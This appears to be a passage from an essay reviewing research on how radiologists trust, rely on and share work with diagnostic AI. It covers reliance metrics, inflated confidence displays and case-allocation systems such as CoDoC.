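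Some problems arise too early in development for settings to fix. In *Towards Clinically Useful AI*, Zając, Andersen and colleagues (2025) observed radiologists and radiographers at nine sites in the same two countries for 67 hours. Thirteen of the 18 radiologists had some experience of AI, but only one participant, a self-described technology enthusiast, used it every day. The paper argues that developers' early decisions about data and models limit what the finished tool can do. It cites an American system that advised emergency doctors on whether to admit patients with heart problems. The advice relied on test results that reached the system after the doctors had decided, so no confidence rating or explanation could have made it useful.

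### Trust beyond the single clinician

A radiologist may form an opinion of a program before she uses it. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have concentrated too much on one clinician using one interface. They trace trust through a system's whole life: before and during development, while its makers gather evidence, in daily use and in the monitoring that follows. Clinicians may hear gossip about a product, know the people who built it or read a trial of it. Later, a trusted senior colleague's opinion may influence the whole team.

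Much of this influence comes from evidence that no interface can supply during use. In a survey of radiologists about BoneXpert, a program that estimates a child's bone age from an X-ray, 71% named clinical evaluation, through performance data and peer-reviewed publications, as the most important source of trust. Browne and colleagues also cite research on tools for antidepressant treatment in which clinicians expected to decide in advance whether to trust a tool, because they had no time to do so at every decision. Clinicians in a hurry may not read an explanation at all. If so, explanations of individual results would be least likely to help on a busy shift, and it would be more important to establish in advance the conditions under which the program fails.

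Working relationships also matter. The team behind Sepsis Watch, a hospital system that warns of sepsis, met leaders of the emergency department every month and trained the nurses who would use it. After a month of use, the hospital's governance committee reviewed feedback and changed the workflow. Through meetings like these, staff can learn where a tool fails and better judge how far to trust it.

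Some of the other methods might increase trust without making it more appropriate. Browne and colleagues recommend a clinical champion, a respected insider who vouches for the system and promotes it to coworkers. A champion who has studied the system's errors can pass on warranted trust, in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because they would change their recommendation if the system got worse. A champion who is merely enthusiastic could raise trust in the system whether or not it works well.

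*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), an interview study about chest X-rays, similarly concludes that transparency should support appropriate reliance, not blind acceptance or rejection. The radiologists and AI developers interviewed agreed that AI should show its uncertainty and make its limits clear. The 2026 scoping review found some sign that trust is already appropriate at the group level, since experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less than juniors, who have more to gain from it. But individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Separate settings for seniors and juniors would do little to fix this unless they also helped each doctor recognise the AI's errors.

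### Whether human-centred design just sells AI

Critics could object that human-centred design is really a way to get radiologists to accept AI. A company earns money when a hospital buys its program, whether or not radiologists rely on it in the right cases. *Trust in Clinical AI* has three authors who worked at Philips, which sells medical imaging systems, and a commercial partner planned to market the chest X-ray tool that Zając and colleagues studied. These interests give developers a reason to prefer designs that increase trust, though they don't make the arguments for human-centred design wrong.

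Researchers also easily confuse the goal of appropriate trust with the goal of adoption. Bergquist and colleagues seek appropriate levels of trust, but also write that professionals must come to trust a system for its implementation to succeed. Chupetlovska and colleagues warn of both over-reliance and under-reliance, but present trust as a neglected reason for the uneven adoption of AI. If the problem is that too few hospitals use AI, more trust looks like the solution, even where people should trust the AI less.

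Advocates can reply that appropriate trust sometimes requires designers to lower trust. Browne and colleagues say that designers should calibrate trust and not simply promote it. They discuss "trust dampening", or lowering a user's expectations when a system is likely to perform badly. A chest X-ray program could warn the radiologist that an image is too blurred for a reliable result, or withhold its marks. BoneXpert rejects unsuitable X-rays automatically, and 48% of the radiologists surveyed said this was important to their trust in it. Showing users when a program is unreliable may thus increase their overall trust in it while reducing their trust in the cases where it would fail. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (2026) likewise calls appropriate trust a much-needed improvement on simply fostering trust.

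This reply answers the objection to the theory, but it doesn't show whether a particular product follows the theory. Browne and colleagues themselves ask whether dampening works as intended. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations of clinical AI often fail to show when the AI is useful to clinicians, and urges researchers to move beyond measures such as trust, reliance and acceptance.

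Acceptance is a particularly poor guide to whether a display helps radiologists. Suppose a program answers a yes-or-no question about 100 X-rays and is right about 80 of them. With the old display, radiologists accept 60 of the 80 correct answers and five of the 20 wrong ones. With a new display, they accept 72 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptance has risen from 65 answers to 90, but the radiologists now reach the right conclusion on 74 X-rays instead of 75.

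## The case for measuring reliance instead of trust

Like acceptance rates, trust scores can mislead, because they measure an attitude, which affects patients only if it changes a decision. Some researchers therefore want to replace trust with appropriate reliance as the target. Some philosophers object more fundamentally that software is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

### What a trust questionnaire misses

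Trust scores predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust scale followed an AI system's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Participants with lower scores made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Someone who checks the advice may still follow it most of the time, because it usually turns out to be right.

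People's trust in a system may change without changing their behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice, so it would have made little difference to anyone affected by their decisions.

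Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the rest also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time without highlights and 39% of the time with them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

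Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, conclude that researchers cannot tell from trust measurements whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without assessing its advice. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of these tested novices. Little of the evidence for measuring reliance therefore comes from experts, which is also a weakness of the case for calibrating trust.

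### Whether anyone can trust software

Schemmer and colleagues' questionnaire about an AI that classifies hotel reviews included the item "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." The item is odd for such a program, and some philosophers would say it reveals a mistake in the idea of trusting AI.

Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. He imagines a thief who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and plans to rob her house next Monday. The thief relies on her to go out, but it would be strange to say that he trusts her to. A man with a chronic illness, however, both relies on and trusts the doctor who has supported him for 15 years.

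Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in several ways. Russell Hardin held that to trust someone is to believe that she takes your interests into account because they are yours. Annette Baier and Karen Jones thought that trust depends on the other person's goodwill. Software has no motives, so it cannot be trusted in either sense. On another account, relying on someone means predicting what she will do, while trusting her means judging that she ought to do it. A doctor who accepts a patient's trust takes on an obligation and deserves blame if she neglects it. But if an AI system misdiagnosed a patient who then died, people would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting AI to trusting the sun to rise, and prefers the term "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI".

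His main concern is the relationship between patients and doctors. As long as AI is another instrument, like a stethoscope, he expects it to have little effect on trust, since the patient still trusts the doctor who interprets the result. That would change if AI outperformed doctors and they had to defer to it. His argument therefore applies less directly to a radiologist who evaluates a program's marks herself. Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, are also concerned with the public. They call the focus on trust ineffective at best and possibly dangerous, because it diverts attention from what would warrant trust.

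The simplest reply is that Lee and See's definition requires only an attitude towards the aid, not goodwill from the machine. But by that definition the thief does trust the homeowner, since he expects her to help him reach his goal and could suffer if she stays in. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, by an international expert panel, similarly defines trust without requiring motives, as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific health care task. Yet the panel also agreed that trust leaves people vulnerable to betrayal, and it is hard to see how something without motives could betray anyone.

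Others look for a compromise over the word "trust". *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a paper on the diagnosis of rare diseases, repeats the concern that calling a technology trustworthy is a category mistake, but also adopts Starke and colleagues' appeal to ordinary language. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a proposal that physicians should have "confidence" in AI, the belief that what has happened before will happen again.

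Who is right makes little difference to designers, because a radiologist could still have too much or too little "confidence" in a program if everyone agreed to use that word instead of "trust". Hatherley gives researchers a reason to drop questions about the AI's intentions, and hospitals a reason to decide which people will answer for its errors. But he does not show that a radiologist's expectations of a program are the wrong thing to calibrate, so the case against trust as a target has to rest on the practical argument and on whether reliance is any easier to measure well.

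### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues' method requires three pieces of information about each case: the person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the person's final judgment. They set aside the cases in which the first judgment and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether a person who agreed from the start relied on the AI or on herself. The other cases provide two measures:

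- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases with a wrong first judgment and right advice in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases with a right first judgment and wrong advice in which the person holds firm.

A radiologist who always used the program well would score 1 on both measures. In an invented example, a radiologist checks 100 X-rays for a fracture, records her opinion, sees the program's answer and decides again. She never changes her mind when the program agrees with her.

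| Her first judgment | Program's advice | X-rays | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 |

She switches to the program's diagnosis on 12 of the 20 X-rays where it could correct her, so her relative AI reliance is 0.60. The other eight are cases of under-reliance. She keeps her own diagnosis on seven of the 10 where the program could mislead her, so her relative self-reliance is 0.70. The other three are cases of over-reliance. She would have been right on 70 X-rays without the program. It corrects 12 of her errors and causes three new ones, for a net gain of nine correct diagnoses out of a possible 20.

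She has improved, but the program alone would have been right on 80 X-rays, one more than she and the program got right together. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. To beat the program, she has to save more diagnoses by overruling its wrong advice than she loses by rejecting its correct advice, but she saves seven and loses eight.

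Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately shows that they can move in opposite directions. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who trusted the AI more had higher relative AI reliance but lower relative self-reliance, though both associations were small. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples also raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. A designer who only tries to raise trust may therefore make users less likely to reject correct advice but more likely to accept incorrect advice.

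Advocates of appropriate trust don't want uniformly higher trust either. But a single trust score taken at the end of an experiment can't show whether participants' trust changed from case to case, while the two reliance measures at least show whether their decisions changed.

### What the rate of agreement hides

Many studies use a simpler measure of reliance, the share of final decisions that agree with the AI. The radiologist in the example ends up agreeing with the program on 85 X-rays, the 70 on which they agreed at first and the 15 on which she switched. Two colleagues who start with the same first judgments could have the same rate of agreement and very different results:

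| | Switches to right advice | Switches to wrong advice | Agrees with program | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The radiologist | 12 | 3 | 85 | 79 |
| First colleague | 15 | 0 | 85 | 85 |
| Second colleague | 5 | 10 | 85 | 65 |

The second colleague would have done better without the program, but her agreement rate gives no hint of it.

Separating the cases where the program is right from those where it is wrong solves only part of the problem. The program is wrong on 20 of the 100 X-rays, and the radiologist agrees with it on 13 of them, so she seems to accept 65% of its wrong advice. But she had already made the same mistake on 10 of those 13, so the program misled her on only three. A hospital that saw only the 65% figure might train her to resist the program, even though she loses more correct diagnoses by rejecting its advice than by following it.

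Experiments also show that a single rate can mislead. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Highlighting the words the model was uncertain about made people agree with it more, but did not reliably make their own answers more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the improvement did not come from catching more of the AI's errors.

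Both measures require people to record a first judgment before they see the AI's advice. This changes the task, because they may become attached to that judgment or think harder than they otherwise would. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their participants switched so rarely. Recording a first judgment also takes time, and many radiologists use software that shows its marks from the start, so they have no unaided judgment to record.

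In screening, the main difficulty is collecting enough relevant cases. If a radiologist and a program each find five of the six cancers among 1,000 women, and miss different ones, the program can correct the radiologist's miss in only one of the 1,000 mammograms. A screening service would need 50,000 mammograms to collect 50 such cases, and would then have to wait to learn which women had cancer. If it calculated the two measures over all women together, the results would mostly reflect decisions about healthy women.

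A service would need separate scores for cancers and for false alarms because people may treat the two differently. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, gave members of the public an AI aid for judging whether skin lesions were cancerous. Participants tended to err towards false alarms, and their own first answer affected how readily they switched to the AI's. A missed cancer also usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, but the two measures count every error equally.

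### Relying too little, or in the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) deal with this last problem in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by giving each decision a payoff, so that a missed cancer can weigh more than a false alarm. They also think the usual definition of appropriate reliance (following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong) leads to contradictions. When people using AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to rely on it too little, yet researchers who apply the usual definition to such experiments have found that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance.

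Guo and colleagues avoid the contradiction by separating two faults. A person's reliance level, or how often she follows the AI when they disagree, can be too high or too low. She may also follow it the right number of times but in the wrong cases, which is a failure of discrimination.

The earlier example of 30 X-rays on which the radiologist and the program disagreed shows the difference, assuming every correct diagnosis counts equally. Twenty of the X-rays are sharp and 10 are blurred. The program is right on 18 of the sharp ones but only two of the blurred ones. The radiologist can tell sharp from blurred, but has no other way to know which answers are wrong. An ideal reader with the same information would follow the program on every sharp image and her own judgment on every blurred one, and would be right on 26 of the 30. This reader's reliance level would be 20 out of 30, or 67%, which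 is the appropriate level here.

The radiologist followed the program on 13 sharp images and two blurred ones. Her reliance level was 15 out of 30, or 50%, so she relied on it too little. To separate the cost of this from the cost of choosing the wrong cases, Guo and colleagues calculate what an ideal reader could achieve at the same reliance level. She would follow the program on 15 of the sharp images and on none of the blurred ones, and could expect to be right on 22 of the 30. With the 60 X-rays that both the radiologist and the program read correctly from the start, the totals are:

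| | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 70 |
| Radiologist with program | 79 |
| Program alone (the rational baseline) | 80 |
| Ideal reader at the radiologist's reliance level | 82 |
| Ideal reader (the rational benchmark) | 86 |
| Perfect use of the program | 90 |

The radiologist loses four diagnoses by following the program too rarely (86 − 82) and three by following it in the wrong cases (82 − 79). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the most the pair could gain over the better of the two working alone, which is six diagnoses (86 − 80). Her reliance loss is 4/6, or 0.67, and her discrimination loss is 3/6, or 0.50. The two add up to more than 1 because she and the program together did worse than the program alone.

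The two losses have different remedies. Telling her how accurate the program is might persuade her to follow it more often, while a warning on blurred images would help her choose when to follow it. The framework also sets a fairer standard than perfection, because even the ideal reader makes four errors that a perfect user would avoid. On Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the ideal reader would score 0.90 and 0.80.

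Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and, in at least one, reached a different conclusion about what had gone wrong. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Explanations did not improve the results, and the researchers suspected that they had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than an ideal reader would, but this barely hurt their performance. Misjudging which of its answers to accept hurt it far more, so making people trust the AI a little less on every question would have gained almost nothing. In another of the experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reader gained little from their judgments, so the experiment could hardly have shown a successful partnership,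 whatever the participants thought of the AI.

These results depend on an estimate of what an ideal reader could have known. Each question is different, so researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on identical questions. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated every outcome as if an ideal reader could have foreseen it. In the X-ray example, this would raise the benchmark from 86 to 90 and the score of the ideal reader at the radiologist's reliance level from 82 to 85. Her reliance loss would rise from four diagnoses to five and her discrimination loss from three to six, so discrimination would appear to be the bigger problem instead of the smaller one. Guo and colleagues repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together and report the same conclusions. A hospital that used the framework would need to do the same check.

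Discrimination is close to what Lee and See call resolution, except that it concerns decisions instead of attitudes. Researchers who measure trust and those who measure reliance both want the radiologist to treat sharp and blurred images differently. Measuring reliance gives better evidence of whether she does, but it doesn't explain her behaviour. If she followed the program too rarely, a hospital would have to ask her why, and one question would be how much she trusted it.

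### Advice that overstates its confidence

Appropriate trust and good decisions can sometimes require opposite designs. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) found in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that people may make better decisions when an AI's stated confidence is higher than it should be.

Participants recruited online answered questions with two options, such as which period a painting came from. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, which stood in for an AI. Participants changed their response only about half the time. The researchers trained a model to predict these reactions, then used it to find how to distort the advice so that the final answers would be most accurate.

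The distortion changed how confident the advice looked, but not which answer it favoured. The displayed confidence is 1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β)), where *A* is the strength of the original advice in log-odds. α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the original confidence, and β sets the minimum displayed confidence. If both are 1, for example, an original confidence of 70% is displayed as 86%, and no advice is displayed with less than 73%.

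The researchers then compared honest and distorted advice on four tasks, with 50 new participants for each. Distorted advice improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. They repeated two of the tasks in Britain, where distorted advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 points for photographs of cities. Distortion probably helped because participants were ignoring advice that was better than their own judgment. In the original data, participants dated 64% of the paintings correctly without help, while the advice was right for 90%.

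The same method could backfire with a radiologist. Suppose she follows a program only when it displays at least 80% confidence, and the program gets 70 of 100 findings right when its actual confidence is 70%. Displaying 86% instead would make her follow it, which would gain 10 correct diagnoses if she would have got 60 right on her own, but lose 10 if she would have got 80 right. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test clinicians or any expert task, and the advice in their experiments was generally more accurate than the participants. They also did not study how people adapt to an AI over time. They acknowledge that their method can mislead users and say it is not suitable for practical use.

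If a future trial showed that inflated scores helped radiologists find more cancers, a designer could make a serious argument for using them, because patients would benefit and every display influences its user somehow. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that the distortion could be seen as a nudge for people who are bad at interpreting probabilities. Someone who cared only about measured reliance would have no reason to object to the inflated scores.

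A designer should not secretly inflate the scores shown to physicians, even if the average result improves. A radiologist can weigh a score against what else she knows, such as a patient history showing that an apparent fracture is an old injury. A false score distorts her judgment most in the cases where she has something to add. She would also have to answer for a decision that somebody else had manipulated. If she found out, she would have good reason to discount every later score, including the accurate ones.

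Designers also have honest ways to pursue the same benefit. They could express the score as a frequency, such as "seven out of ten findings like this are real". Cao and colleagues found that this format may help people adjust their reliance. A hospital that wants its radiologists to follow the program on a certain kind of finding can write that instruction into its protocol and show them the results that justify it.

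## The case for giving radiologists and AI separate tasks

A hospital that requires radiologists to follow the program on a certain kind of finding has already made the decision for them, and it could stop asking them to judge those findings at all. Advocates of role separation want to divide the work this way because they don't think a diagnosis should depend on someone trusting the program the right amount in every case. A radiologist has only seconds to decide how far to trust it, many times a day, while a hospital can decide once, using the results of thousands of past cases.

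### Rajpurkar and Topol's three models

Rajpurkar and Topol argue for separate tasks in *Beyond Assistance*, a July 2025 editorial in the journal Radiology. They challenge the assumption that radiologists read better when they work with AI on the same images. They think this arrangement leads to both automation bias and its opposite, automation neglect, in which radiologists discount correct suggestions. Carey, in *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, quotes their conclusion that neither full integration nor complete automation is the best solution.

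Rajpurkar and Topol propose three models. In the AI-first model, the AI starts the work, for instance by gathering relevant history from the patient's electronic records, and the radiologist then interprets the images. They accept that AI will have to get much better at handling such context before hospitals can use this model widely. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist reads the images and the AI does the later work, such as condensing the radiologist's detailed findings into a short impression with a diagnosis and recommendations.

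The third model, case allocation, divides the patients instead of the steps. The AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest. The software might clear normal examinations, use each examination's risk to decide how many people read it, or route cases by complexity. In *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025), Rajpurkar called this the most promising approach. A department could also switch between models. RSNA gives the example of a trauma centre that uses the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching junior doctors.

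The two sequential models reduce the need for trust less than they appear to. A radiologist who starts from an AI summary of the patient's history has to trust that it left nothing out, and she can't check without opening the records herself. If the AI writes the impression, she has to read it closely enough to notice a wrong recommendation. Case allocation is the only model that frees her from judging the AI's work, and it does so only for cases that she or the AI handles alone.

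Rajpurkar and Topol ask hospitals to pilot the models in real clinical conditions, measure accuracy, efficiency, radiologists' satisfaction and patient outcomes, and publish the results openly. They also propose a clinical certification for AI systems, perhaps from independent bodies, because the FDA's safety review does not cover how well a system fits into hospital work.

Rajpurkar has a commercial interest in the outcome. In 2024 he and his father founded a2z Radiology AI, which is developing software to detect hundreds of conditions in a single scan. The company could gain if hospitals let AI handle cases alone. But Rajpurkar also raised a possibility that weakens his own case for separation. He told Orenstein that such general systems "might completely change this equation", since the evidence of bias comes from narrower tools and radiologists might work much better with the newer ones.

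### When people and AI do better together

Research in other fields partly supports the claim that AI assistance helps less than expected. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI scored on average 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how most radiologists use AI.

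The average conceals a sharp split. When the AI alone was better than the people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. When the people alone were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. One research team used the same experimental design, with an equally accurate AI, for both kinds of task:

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
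| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, giving the radiologist and the AI separate tasks makes most sense where the AI is better than the radiologist. Where the radiologist is better, she could perform worse without the AI's output than with it.

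The meta-analysis provides much less evidence on whether separation works, because only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

A later randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, fits the general pattern. Clinicians who used only conventional resources scored 75% on diagnostic cases. Those who also had AI scored 85% if they consulted it first and 82% if they gave their own opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%, so the clinicians gained a great deal from it but added nothing measurable. But Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Orenstein that results like this show the need to train clinicians to use AI well.

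### How to allocate the cases

To allocate cases, a hospital needs past examinations with known diagnoses, which it groups into bands by AI score. For each band, it estimates the harm from errors if the AI reads alone, the radiologist reads alone or the two read together, and then chooses the least harmful option.

Here are the numbers of errors in an invented set of 1,000 examinations, counting every error equally for now:

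| AI score | Exams | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 600 | 6 (1%) | 12 (2%) | 9 (1.5%) |
| Middle | 300 | 45 (15%) | 30 (10%) | 33 (11%) |
| High | 100 | 5 (5%) | 8 (8%) | 6 (6%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 56 | 50 | 48 |

Having the radiologist and the AI read together is the best method if the hospital must use the same one for every examination, but it isn't the best in any one band. If the AI reads the low and high bands and the radiologist reads the middle one, they make 6 + 30 + 5 = 41 errors, and she reads 300 examinations instead of 1,000.

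The rule allows assistance. If she and the AI together made only 27 errors in the middle band, the hospital should have them read those cases together, and total errors would fall to 38. Rajpurkar has since suggested a similar approach, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would read the rest, seeing AI help only when they are unsure.

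Counting missed cancers as worse than false alarms can change the allocation completely. Suppose the AI clears every examination in the low band and flags every one in the high band. All six of its errors in the low band are then missed cancers, and all five in the high band are false alarms. If a missed cancer counts as much as 10 false alarms, the costs might look like this, leaving joint reading aside:

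| AI score | AI: missed cancers, false alarms | Cost | Radiologist: missed cancers, false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6, 0 | 60 | 1, 11 | 21 |
| Middle | 5, 40 | 90 | 4, 26 | 66 |
| High | 0, 5 | 5 | 3, 5 | 35 |
| Total | 11, 45 | 155 | 8, 42 | 122 |

The allocation that made the fewest errors now has a weighted error total of 60 + 66 + 5 = 131, which is worse than leaving everything to the radiologist. The best choice is to give her the low band as well, which reduces the total to 21 + 66 + 5 = 92. This produces 47 errors instead of 41, but fewer missed cancers. She also reads 900 examinations, so the hospital saves little of her time.

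More than 100 of these 1,000 patients have cancer, so the example fits a clinic for women with lumps. In screening, the low band would contain far fewer cancers for the AI to miss. Nina Kottler of Radiology Partners, an American radiology practice, told Orenstein that where disease is rare, AI is more reliable for ruling it out than for finding it. So an AI might safely read the low band alone in screening even if it should not do so in the clinic.

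### What people add when they see the AI's assessment

Having radiologists and AI read scans together is hard to evaluate because people react to what the AI shows them. They may follow it too little, or put in less effort because its confidence appears high. A hospital can't try every possible arrangement to find the best one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to compare arrangements without testing each one, and reports an experiment that tried it with people judging whether statements were true.

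Their method needs one curve, V(x), which gives the share of cases that people classify correctly when the AI tells them a statement has probability x of being true. The AI's probability scores must be calibrated. Without a person, the AI would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should automate the case if this probability is higher than V(x), and have a person decide if V(x) is higher.

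The designer can also use the shape of the curve to decide how much to tell that person. Suppose the AI rates half of a group of statements at 40% and half at 60%. The designer could show people these figures or only the 50% average. If the curve bends upwards, people do at least as well on average with the separate figures, so the designer has no reason to hide them. If it bends downwards, for instance because people stop making an effort when the AI seems sure, they can make better decisions with vaguer information.

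In the first stage of the experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access and rated how likely each statement was to be true. People correctly judged 62% of the statements that it rated at 50%, so they had information that it lacked. But when it rated a statement below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept its answer. They also spent about 40% less time on statements it rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

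In the second stage, new participants tried five arrangements based on these results. The table adds the accuracy of the AI alone for comparison:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People judge every statement without AI | 68.9% |
| People judge every statement and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People judge every statement and see one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI judges every statement | 73.3% |
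| AI judges the confident cases, people the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI judges the confident cases, people the rest with AI | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than either people with AI or the AI alone. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they still judged added only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. A probability near 50% gave them little information. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical model combining the AI's probabilities with people's own assessments could reach 75.3%, so even a perfect way of weighing the two would have gained little more.

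The August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, if people responded to its probabilities in the same way. With web access, Sol alone would be right 86.4% of the time. People who saw its probability for every statement would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of statements between people and Sol would still give people 13.9% of them, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but would be only 0.4 points more accurate than Sol alone. With a better AI, people could still do a fair share of the work but have almost no effect on accuracy.

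Radiology differs from this experiment in ways that could make assistance more valuable. The participants were laypeople who followed the AI too little mainly because they overrated their own information, whereas an earlier experiment found that professional radiologists underrated the AI's information. More importantly, the participants saw only a probability. A radiology program can also outline a spot that the radiologist has overlooked, which may help her even if the program's confidence is low. The experiment is good evidence that shared judgment can add very little, but it does not show how much marking overlooked spots would help.

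### Software that learns when to defer

Researchers in medical imaging have built systems that learn from past cases which new ones to give to clinicians and which to AI. One is CoDoC, developed mainly at Google. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023. CoDoC works with an existing diagnostic program without changing it. It uses past cases for which it has the program's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis to estimate at which scores the clinicians are more likely than the program to be right. It refers new cases with those scores to clinicians and uses the program's answer for the rest.

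Cancers are so rare that the cut-off scores that work best in the training data may do so only by chance. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing made little difference with large training sets, but it did better than a simple search for cut-offs in an American dataset with few cancers.

Dvijotham and colleagues used British records of 25,856 women whose mammograms had gone through the usual double reading. If only the cases CoDoC deferred had gone to double reading, screening would have found as many cancers and cut recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Each mammogram would have needed an average of 0.7 human readings instead of 2.1.

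But dividing the cases doesn't always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that use chest X-rays to pick out people for tuberculosis tests. It improved on three of them. With the two best programs, it gained almost nothing, even when the researchers trained it on the same cases they tested it on. No rule based on those two programs' scores could have usefully combined them with the radiologists, who were considerably less accurate. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before it changes anybody's work.

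Other studies favour letting the AI read first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of finding acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest X-rays. The AI alone was 84.7% accurate and physicians alone 80.8%. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and deferred to a physician if unsure, against 82.4% when the physician read first and deferred to the AI. The confidence intervals overlap, so the ranking is uncertain.

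The rule for deferring cases to doctors also affects how much work they have left. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared two systems for detecting fluid around the lungs. Both reached the same accuracy score, but one deferred 69% of patients to a doctor, while the other, which took account of its own uncertainty, deferred only 36%.

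CoDoC's results come from simulations, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The British readers had judged every mammogram, easy and hard. A radiologist who received only the deferred ones would see a different mix, probably with more cancer in it, and might recall women more readily or tire sooner. Her earlier error rates would then be a poor predictor of her performance on the deferred cases. Agarwal and colleagues tested their divisions on people who judged only the remaining cases, but those people were not radiologists.

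### When error rates change

Allocating tasks well depends on accurate error rates, which can differ between hospitals or change over time. In the first invented example, suppose a new scanner raises the AI's error rate in the low band from 1% to 3%. The AI now makes 18 errors there instead of six. Total errors rise from 41 to 53, so the hospital would do better to have the radiologist read everything. Nobody would notice at first, because nobody looks at those 600 examinations any more. With an assistive program, the radiologist would have a chance to spot the errors.

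Advocates can reply that each hospital should decide how to divide the work between radiologists and AI. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved a diagnostic program to an American screening centre it had not been trained for, the program's accuracy fell. They retrained CoDoC on that centre's cases, and it referred more of them to radiologists where the program had become less reliable. Compared with a single radiologist, CoDoC would have cut recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 while finding as many cancers.

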